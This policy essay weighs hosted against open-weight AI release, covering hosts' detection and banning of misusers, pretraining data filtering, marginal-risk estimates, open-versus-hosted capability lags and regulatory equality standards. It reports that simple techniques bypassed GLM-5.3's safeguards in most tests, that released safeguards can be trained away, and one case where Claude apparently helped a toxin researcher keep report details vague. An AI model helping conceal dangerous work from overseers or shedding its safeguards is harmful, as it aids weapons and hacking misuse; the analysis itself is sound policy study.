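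Anthropic's biology filter is designed mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, so it deliberately lets some other work through. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national programme and asked it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The same research could also lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to limit them to vetted users and store enough data to detect misuse.

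Hosts also depend on tips from others. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). A host may see only one part of an operation, because attackers can use different AI models at different stages (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian campaign that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT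 Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

These cases do not yield a detection rate, because nobody knows how much misuse went unnoticed. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and both companies sell hosted access and benefit from showing that they can police it. Still, Anthropic describes its failures in some detail, and even those left records. Its investigators could reconstruct the activist's month of attacks, including the targets and the tools. If the activist had used a private copy of an open-weight model, there would have been no such records.

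### Surveillance as a deterrent

Logs may also deter people whom no host catches. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that even if attackers using hosted models kept their fake accounts open and got the model to help, the provider stored their methods, goals and targets, which defenders might later read. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents in the nine months before GLM-5.2 came out. That model can carry out long hacking tasks and runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

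The argument is plausible but hard to test, since a deterred attacker leaves no trace. Anthropic's cases show that many attackers were not deterred. One was a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of its operations, from building target lists for phishing to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, although a person still made each targeting decision. Some attackers tried to hide by using stolen keys, which put someone else's name on the traffic. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build targeting software also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic does not say why, and the reason could have been secrecy, convenience or cost.

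Attackers were still using Claude in the summer of 2026, after GLM-5.2 became available. Perhaps the hosted models were better, or easier to set up. If so, attackers may value privacy less than Saxe supposes, at least while the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. As that gap narrows, they would lose less capability by moving to a private copy.

Saxe does not conclude that governments should restrict open weights. He wants defenders to get the best hosted models quickly, even if that sometimes gives attackers access too. He objects that defenders were denied Mythos, a model its developer monitors around the clock.

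### Safeguards meant to survive release

A publisher that cannot supervise a model after release can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and researchers find that knowledge hard to remove afterwards. Filtering the text before pretraining therefore looks more promising than teaching the finished model to refuse. Casper and colleagues do not expect any safeguard to be permanent. Somebody with enough data can undo it by training the model further, so the practical aim is to make undoing it laborious.

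In 2025, O'Brien and co-authors used a multi-stage filter to remove dangerous biology from a model's training data. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model. It substantially reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A second group got similar results, but OpenAI's researchers found that a version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

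Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, think the details of the method may explain the difference, but they cannot be sure because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering out a narrow topic or filtering to change a general tendency such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Mistakes are also expensive, because the developer may not discover them until the end of a long training run.

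Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed the worst case, a model that somebody had tampered with. An assessment like this adds no protection, but it lets a developer assume that the safeguards will fail when deciding whether to release a model. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models on the test, open and hosted, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities to those already available. It published the model, and other open-weight models had scored about as well.

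The most recent evidence is about hacking. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (code that uses a software flaw), according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself. The company had noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. It traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

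Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. It gave each version the source code and compiled copy of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. Each version had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets included the Linux kernel with its usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same in-house test.

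| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason may be that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, so Moonshot was filtering the later stages of training, after the base model had already learned a great deal. The other is probably that finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to attack the program or to fix it. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap as an open problem for data filtering.

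Moonshot wanted only to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with an open-weight model, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, a cut of 9.5 points may be enough, but it does not come close to replacing a host's ability to refuse a request and close the account.

### Privacy, power and inspection

Defenders of open weights reply that a host's controls over criminals also apply to everyone else. Anthropic's report illustrates how much a host can see. While investigating a hacking group in Hunan, the company worked out that two members were undergraduates, what they were studying, and that one was interviewing for a job at a particular security firm. These people were attacking others, but the technology does not limit such scrutiny to attackers.

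Customers may not even know which company sees their requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought Moonshot was handling the requests, thereby exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic, an American competitor. Someone who runs the Kimi weights on their own machine avoids this exposure and knows which model is answering.

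Privacy and monitoring conflict. A business may choose zero data retention to protect its clients, and the same arrangement hid the chikungunya researchers' work from Anthropic. Requiring hosts to keep more data would make misuse easier to catch, but it would reduce privacy for every honest customer who has a good reason for secrecy.

The host also decides what counts as misuse and who may be a customer. Anthropic banned the researchers who worked on venoms and toxins for using Claude from countries it does not serve, though it said it was not claiming they intended harm. It may have been right to be cautious, but the scientists had no say in the rule. A government can also impose its preferences through the company, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

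Releasing the weights also lets outside researchers study how a model works internally and test it without needing the developer's permission or worrying that it will change partway through. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Hosted access can restrict testing more. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the government testers ran only a selection of their evaluations on it because of the way it was hosted.

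Outsiders can also find faults in hosted models, as they did with GPT-4o, and the host can then act on them for every user. Inspecting an open-weight model helps improve the next version more than the copies already in circulation. Developers could also provide much of the benefit of outside inspection by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, although they would then be choosing their own inspectors.

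### How the difference varies by harm

The harm that a host prevents by banning people depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of harmful activity that the host detects, r the share of the harm still to come when it acts, and s the share of that remaining harm that happens anyway because the people it bans carry on elsewhere. If the harm is spread evenly across cases, bans prevent this share of the total:

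d × r × (1 − s)

If all three quantities are one half, bans prevent an eighth of the harm. Deterrence and refusals prevent additional harm. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the cases suggest that they vary widely between kinds of harm.

Hosting a model gives the most control over harm that takes a long time and many exchanges, such as romance scams and influence campaigns. The people running them have to keep returning to the model, so the host has many chances to notice them and may do so before most of the harm occurs. The host has no such chances when they use a private copy instead.

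Break-ins are quicker. One criminal in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban the next day would have been too late for that victim. A ban could still protect the next victim, and the logs can help investigators warn organisations on the attacker's list. Judging by Moonshot's results, lasting safeguards do little to make up for the loss of bans and logs here.

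In biology, a few conversations with a model may be enough to enable harm. One customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses, including the experimental design, in about an hour. Refusing a dangerous request at the time therefore matters more than detecting it afterwards. A host's filters can stop a novice who asks about known weapons, but an expert whose work could equally serve medicine is much harder to stop. Filtering training data has had its best results in biology, so an open-weight developer could narrow the difference in risk between open and hosted models more there than in hacking, if the method holds up in the largest models.

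Hosting makes the least difference for governments and other groups that can run their own systems. For them, s is close to 1 once an adequate open-weight model exists, as one did for the intelligence service in Mali.

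## Marginal risk

Withholding weights, like banning a criminal from a hosted model, prevents little harm if people can easily find a substitute. So the third premise, that release adds more expected harm than hosting, depends on what people could do if the weights stayed private. Researchers call the harm that a release adds beyond this baseline its marginal risk.

### The baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their complaint was that many warnings about open models described what a model could do without asking whether a search engine or a hosted model could do the same. They proposed six steps for assessing a risk:

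1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. An open-weight model can write a convincing email, but so can a hosted model or a patient criminal. Email providers also block many such messages by checking the sender and the links, which works much the same whoever wrote the text. The added harm may therefore be small even though the model is good at the task. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws as of 2024, and considerable for sexual deepfakes of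 real people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises an objection to this method. Each release may add only a little risk, but these additions can accumulate into a large increase. If every release raised the expected harm by 5 per cent, 14 releases would nearly double it. A regulator who looked only at marginal risk could approve all 14, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

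The right baseline for marginal risk depends on who is deciding. A developer controls only its own release, so it should ask how much risk that release adds when other open models are already available. A government writing a rule for all releases should compare the risk with and without the rule. It can't dismiss the rule on the grounds that other open models exist, because the rule would also apply to their successors.

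### How far open models trail hosted ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, pairs each leading open-weight model with a hosted model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or breaking into a website, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

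Simulated attacks on whole networks showed a longer lag. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because the tests covered only a few networks. The networks were also undefended, so the results are of little use for predicting how an attack on a well-guarded company would go.

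The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar figures by combining several benchmarks into one score. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months.

Models only a few months apart can differ widely in ability. On ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points, compared with 38 per cent for Opus 4.8, 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

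Comparisons between models also depend on the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 at 91 per cent on a public set of hard science questions, because all the leading models now score near the top. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers can leak into its training data, so private tests are better evidence.

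Two later estimates of the lag differ. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. In December Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best hosted models open to the public, using general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both estimates can be right, since a model can catch up faster in general ability than in hacking. Moonshot had also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

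| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All abilities tested | 6 months |
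| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Leading open-weight models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

These figures do not measure how long an attacker has to wait. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models when it tested them, so the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than what a customer can get them to do. Some hosted models were also never open to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so an ordinary criminal could not use it. The first open-weight model to match it could therefore add a great deal to what criminals can do, even if it arrives months later.

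Price is also part of the baseline. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but it was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on short tasks that both always solved. A criminal who would not spend $12.50 on each of a thousand small targets might be willing to spend 28 cents on each.

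### Why a short lag cuts both ways

Supporters of restriction argue that a short lag lets dangerous abilities reach everyone, without a host's filters, soon after they first appear. The lag is also the time defenders have to prepare, and AISI concludes that this time is now short.

Opponents of heavier restrictions argue that when the lag is short, blocking one release achieves little, because another developer will soon publish something similar. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 about six weeks later, on 27 July. But K3 needs far more chips than GLM-5.2, so if somebody had blocked GLM-5.2, a small criminal group might have had to wait longer for a model it could afford to run.

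The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability therefore carries most of the marginal risk, and the fifth carries very little. For the same reason, a rule that covered every developer could delay attackers much longer than a ban on one model. If the rule bound only American companies, attackers could wait for the next Chinese release.

### Who gains from a release

Attackers and defenders may wait different lengths of time for a substitute. Commey's model of release policy depends on this difference. It divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminals; defenders, including the many volunteers and small organisations that maintain software; and opportunists, who attack only when it is easy.

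While a developer withholds its weights, each group looks for a substitute. It might steal the weights, copy the model's abilities through distillation, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another company's release. Each route has a yearly rate of success, and these rates add up to the group's total rate, λ (lambda). If λ is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

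Releasing the weights gives the model to everyone immediately. It adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway, so its expected addition to a group's capability after t years is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of just over a year, and at 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 17 months. Opportunists have almost no other routes, so their rate is close to zero. The table gives the addition as a share of the model's full usefulness.

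| Time after release | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

On these numbers, withholding a model holds back defenders more than the most dangerous attackers, because defenders take longer to find substitutes. However, Commey presents the rates as illustrations and has no measurements to support them. The table also assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides. With Commey's baseline values, 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, the additions to expected capability after a year are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.47. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, the result reverses. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, a release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after a year as to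 the defenders'. Large software companies may find substitutes that quickly, since hosts invite them to use new models early, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program probably doesn't.

Whether the harm outweighs the benefit may depend on opportunists. Comparing the two means multiplying the capability each group gains by the harm it does or prevents per unit. If opportunists do as much harm per unit as professionals, the weighted total after one year is 1.39 for the harmful groups and 0.50 for defenders, so a unit of defence would have to prevent 2.8 times as much harm as a unit of attack causes for the benefit to match the harm. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm per unit, the harmful total falls to 0.49 and the two sides roughly balance. These weights are invented, and they leave out the lasting losses and the wider benefits of openness. The comparison still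 shows that a claim about intelligence services settles little if a release mainly creates many new amateurs.

The same formula can be used to compare blocking one release with restricting all of them. Suppose that other companies' open-weight models account for 0.60 of the attackers' λ of 0.95. An effective rule for all developers would then reduce λ to 0.35. After a year, 70 per cent of attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 39 per cent if only one company held back. The rule would also slow down defenders who relied on open models.

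A government that already has an equivalent model is the opposite extreme. For that government, λ is effectively infinite, and withholding the weights deprives it of nothing. Commey concludes that control is then justified only if the amateur misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders give up.

Each of Commey's four policies is best under some assumptions. Across the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent, a head start for chosen defenders followed by publication in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Widening the ranges of the assumptions raised permanent control's share to 32.3 per cent, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7 per cent, so we cannot tell from the shares which policy is best. The direction in which each assumption shifts the results is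 more useful. For example, permanent control was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when amateur misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest.

The favourable result for release with safeguards depends on the assumption that removable safeguards still deter casual users. In the baseline, Commey assumes that they prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, which may be too generous for present models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. An amateur may not have to remove the safeguards, since one skilled person can do it and upload the altered model for everyone else.

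### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to testing both sides' arguments. The company had trained it to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, the opposite of what Moonshot later did with K3.1 Pro. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark, which put it ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and it ranked behind only those two at building attacks. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and then published them.

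In September Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

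Other testers broadly confirm the ability, though they disagree about how far it extends. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular set it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once and the other ten never. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

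Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave the best-known reply. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence of much change. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up a growing problem without transforming it. He treated the warnings as a prediction that events could refute, citing among others the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

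Later that month researchers disclosed a rush of critical software flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in the code-hosting service GitLab, and people began to talk about a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software, though he still expects people to muddle through.

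Lambert and Anthropic disagree less than they appear to, because Anthropic's finding is about what attackers can now do and Lambert's is about what they have visibly done. Attacks that are now possible cause harm only after several more steps. Lambert gives the example of an attack that Epoch AI built against the Firefox browser using GLM-5.3. It could let a web page copy files from a visitor's computer without a click, but a criminal would still have to bring victims to the page.

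The absence of visible harm is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that the marginal risk is low. A month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious break-in, and investigators may see the damage without learning which model, if any, caused it. Black October is just as hard to interpret as evidence that the risk is high. People often report flaws so that others can fix them, and the disclosures do not show how much of the increase came from open-weight models.

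### Commercial interests

Most of the organisations making these arguments have money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access to models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it designed the test in which its own models did better. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open models, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more of them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

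According to Lawfare, an anonymous source described as close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The essay *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses providers of hosted models of stepping up this lobbying because open models have almost caught up with theirs.

Open developers also have a commercial interest in release, because publishing a strong model attracts users and investors. Z.ai was worth about $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July, on revenue of $105 million the year before, according to CAISI. Commey observes that a company may release too much when openness wins it customers or undercuts a rival's product but the harm from misuse falls on others.

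This is a reason to give more weight to results that a government institute or a competitor has reproduced, though it doesn't make any measurement wrong. By that standard, GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks is well established. The claim that its safeguards are weaker than Claude's depends more on Anthropic's word, although weaker safeguards are unsurprising in an open-weight model.

### Recorded attacks with open models

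There are public cases of attackers using open-weight models, but they rarely show what the open weights added. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a campaign in which AI agents worked together to steal passwords and other data from an Asian government it did not name. The next day Taiwan said that an AI-driven campaign had targeted it the month before, and that it had fully investigated the sources and methods. Its statement did not mention China, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

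Axios reported that the attackers had used "open-source AI agents". This report alone does not establish that they ran open weights on their own machines. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as running commands on a computer, and an open-source agent can send its requests to a hosted model.

A second case has the same limitation. *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents* (Kathir, 2026) describes an intrusion campaign against government systems whose operators relied on all three model families. Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight and Claude is hosted, so these attackers did not depend on open weights alone. They may have used the open models because Claude refused some of the work, or only because those models were cheaper. To estimate the marginal risk, an investigator would need to know how far the operators would have got without Qwen and DeepSeek.

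The surveillance platform in Mali is clearer evidence, because it ran on local models and kept working after Anthropic's ban. But nobody has shown what the intelligence service would have used if no open-weight model had existed.

### Attack and defence in software

If a release helps defenders more than attackers, its marginal risk can be negative. Joshua Saxe regards GLM-5.2 as a security emergency but thinks wide access may favour defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. They also have more to gain from AI, because skilled and well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by conventional means. Saxe notes that tools for AI-written scams have been available for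 years without transforming what attackers do.

Defenders have had substantial results with AI models so far. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the July break-in. But the Glasswing defenders used a hosted model under controlled access, so their success supports giving defenders strong models and does not show that everyone needs the weights.

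Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Commey observes that producing possible attacks often takes fewer resources than validating every repair, and that an attacker needs only one weak component. If a company has 20 serious flaws and a 95 per cent chance of repairing each in time, the chance that at least one stays open is 64 per cent. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

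Saxe's argument is strongest for organisations with security staff and for software that updates itself, and much weaker for a hospital running old equipment that nobody maintains. According to Saxe, open weights also let attackers search in private for flaws that a program's makers do not know about.

### Biology

Defence is much slower in biology. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in record time, but that was still about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and producing and distributing enough doses took even longer.

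Commey's formula for a head start shows how much the speed of defenders matters. In the baseline for software, chosen defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. If attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate, a one-year head start succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If defenders took five years on average, it would succeed 12 per cent of the time, and an unlimited head start would succeed only 17 per cent of the time. The five years are an assumption, and some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might arrive sooner. Still, the argument that a release helps defenders as much as attackers is much weaker when defenders cannot quickly turn a model's answers into protection.

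Scientific papers already contain a great deal of dangerous biological information, and an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which limits what any model adds. But hosts block biological requests more strictly than most other requests, so an open model may answer far more of them than a hosted one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not test whether the answers were correct, so its results measure the weakness of the safeguards but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

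Settling the question from experience will also take longer in biology. Cyberattacks happen every day, so a large change should eventually appear in the records. But suppose open-weight models doubled the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, from 1 to 2 per cent. The chance of a year without one would fall only from 99 to 98 per cent, so several years without an epidemic would provide almost no evidence about whether the risk had changed. Lambert's test, waiting to see whether the predicted harm arrives, works tolerably well for hacking, but in biology a regulator would have to rely on laboratory studies of how much a model helps people, and on a judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

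## Equal treatment

Even if publishing a model's weights adds more expected harm than hosting an equally capable model, developers of open-weight models can object that stricter rules discriminate against them. The fourth premise of the argument for heavier restriction is that such rules are not discriminatory, because the extra harm justifies treating these developers differently.

### When two models are alike

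Aristotle thought that justice gives equal shares to equals and unequal shares to unequals, an idea now usually expressed as treating like cases alike. Applying it requires knowing which similarities count. In the *Politics*, he argues that the best flutes should go to the best players, not to people of noble birth, because noble birth does not make anyone play better. A difference between people justifies a difference in treatment only if it is relevant to the purpose at hand.

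Safety rules exist to limit harm, so a model's capability is clearly relevant to them. A developer's nationality is not relevant in itself, nor is whether it earns its money from subscriptions or chips. It is harder to decide whether the way a developer makes a model available is relevant. Suppose one company hosts a model and another publishes the weights of an identical one. The two models have the same capabilities, but people will do more harm with the published one if a host can stop misuse that a publisher can't.

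### Three standards of equality

"The same rules for open and closed models" can mean at least three things:

- **Same procedure:** every developer runs the same tests and files the same reports. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk work this way.
- **Same capability limit:** nobody may offer a model above a certain level of ability, whether hosted or released. A training-compute cap is a rough version of this.
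- **Same residual risk:** nobody may offer a model whose expected harm, after safeguards, exceeds a fixed ceiling.

An example shows how far apart the last two are. Let a model's raw harm be the harm to expect from it with no safeguards at all, and let s be the share of misuse that its safeguards stop. The residual risk is then raw harm × (1 − s). If the ceiling is 20 units of expected harm for everyone, the most raw harm a model may carry is

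20 ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose a rule limits every model to 20 units of harm after safeguards. If a host's safeguards stop 90 per cent of misuse, and those that survive in released weights stop 30 per cent, the rule allows a hosted model up to 200 units of harm before safeguards and a released model up to 28.6, a sevenfold difference.

| Raw harm | Left if hosted | Left if released | Capability limit of 100 | Residual-risk limit of 20 |
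|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 17.5 | Host or release | Host or release |
| 100 | 10 | 70 | Host or release | Host only |
| 250 | 25 | 175 | Neither | Neither |

No single capability limit keeps both hosted and released models near the ceiling. If the government sets the limit at 28.6 to keep releases safe, it blocks hosted models that would leave only about 3 units of harm. If it sets the limit at 200, a developer may release a model that leaves 140 units.

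The sevenfold difference comes from two invented percentages. If a host's safeguards stopped only 80 per cent of misuse, the difference would fall to three and a half times. If instead filtering the training data raised the share of misuse stopped in released weights to 60 per cent, a released model could carry 50 units, and the difference would be fourfold. A developer can therefore gain more freedom to publish by building safeguards that last, which it could not do under a flat ban. The availability of other models does not necessarily change the ratio. If four fifths of the misuse would happen with them anyway, and the regulator counts only the remainder, both limits rise fivefold.

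The weakness of a residual-risk limit is that it depends on estimates of how well safeguards work, which developers have reasons to exaggerate. Overestimates do more harm with hosted models. Suppose both kinds of safeguards stop ten percentage points less misuse than the developers promised. A released model at its limit then leaves 22.9 units of harm, 14 per cent over the ceiling, while a hosted model at its limit leaves 40, double the ceiling. Because the limit allows hosts so much more on the basis of their safeguards, a regulator who wants to treat both sides fairly has to check the hosts' claims more strictly.

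The regulator also has to account for other ways a host can fail. If the hosted weights have a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, and a stolen copy does as much harm as a published one, the average share of misuse that gets through rises from 10 to 13 per cent, which lowers the limit for the hosted model from 200 to 154.

A sevenfold difference in raw harm may not be a large difference in time. If the raw harm of the best models doubled every four months, it would rise from 28.6 to 200 in about 11 months. That is still slightly longer than any lag that AISI, CAISI and others have measured between open and hosted models, so on these figures the rule would put open-weight developers further behind than they already are.

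### The July letter and the replies to it

The public argument about open weights in the summer of 2026 began with a threatened ban. On 24 July, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push against Chinese models, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

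The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because hosted models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default.

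Much of this is an argument against a ban, and it doesn't show whether the signatories would accept a test that some open models fail. Their demand for demonstrated harm is reasonable for phishing or fraud, but much less reasonable for engineered epidemics, because it could be met only after an epidemic had happened.

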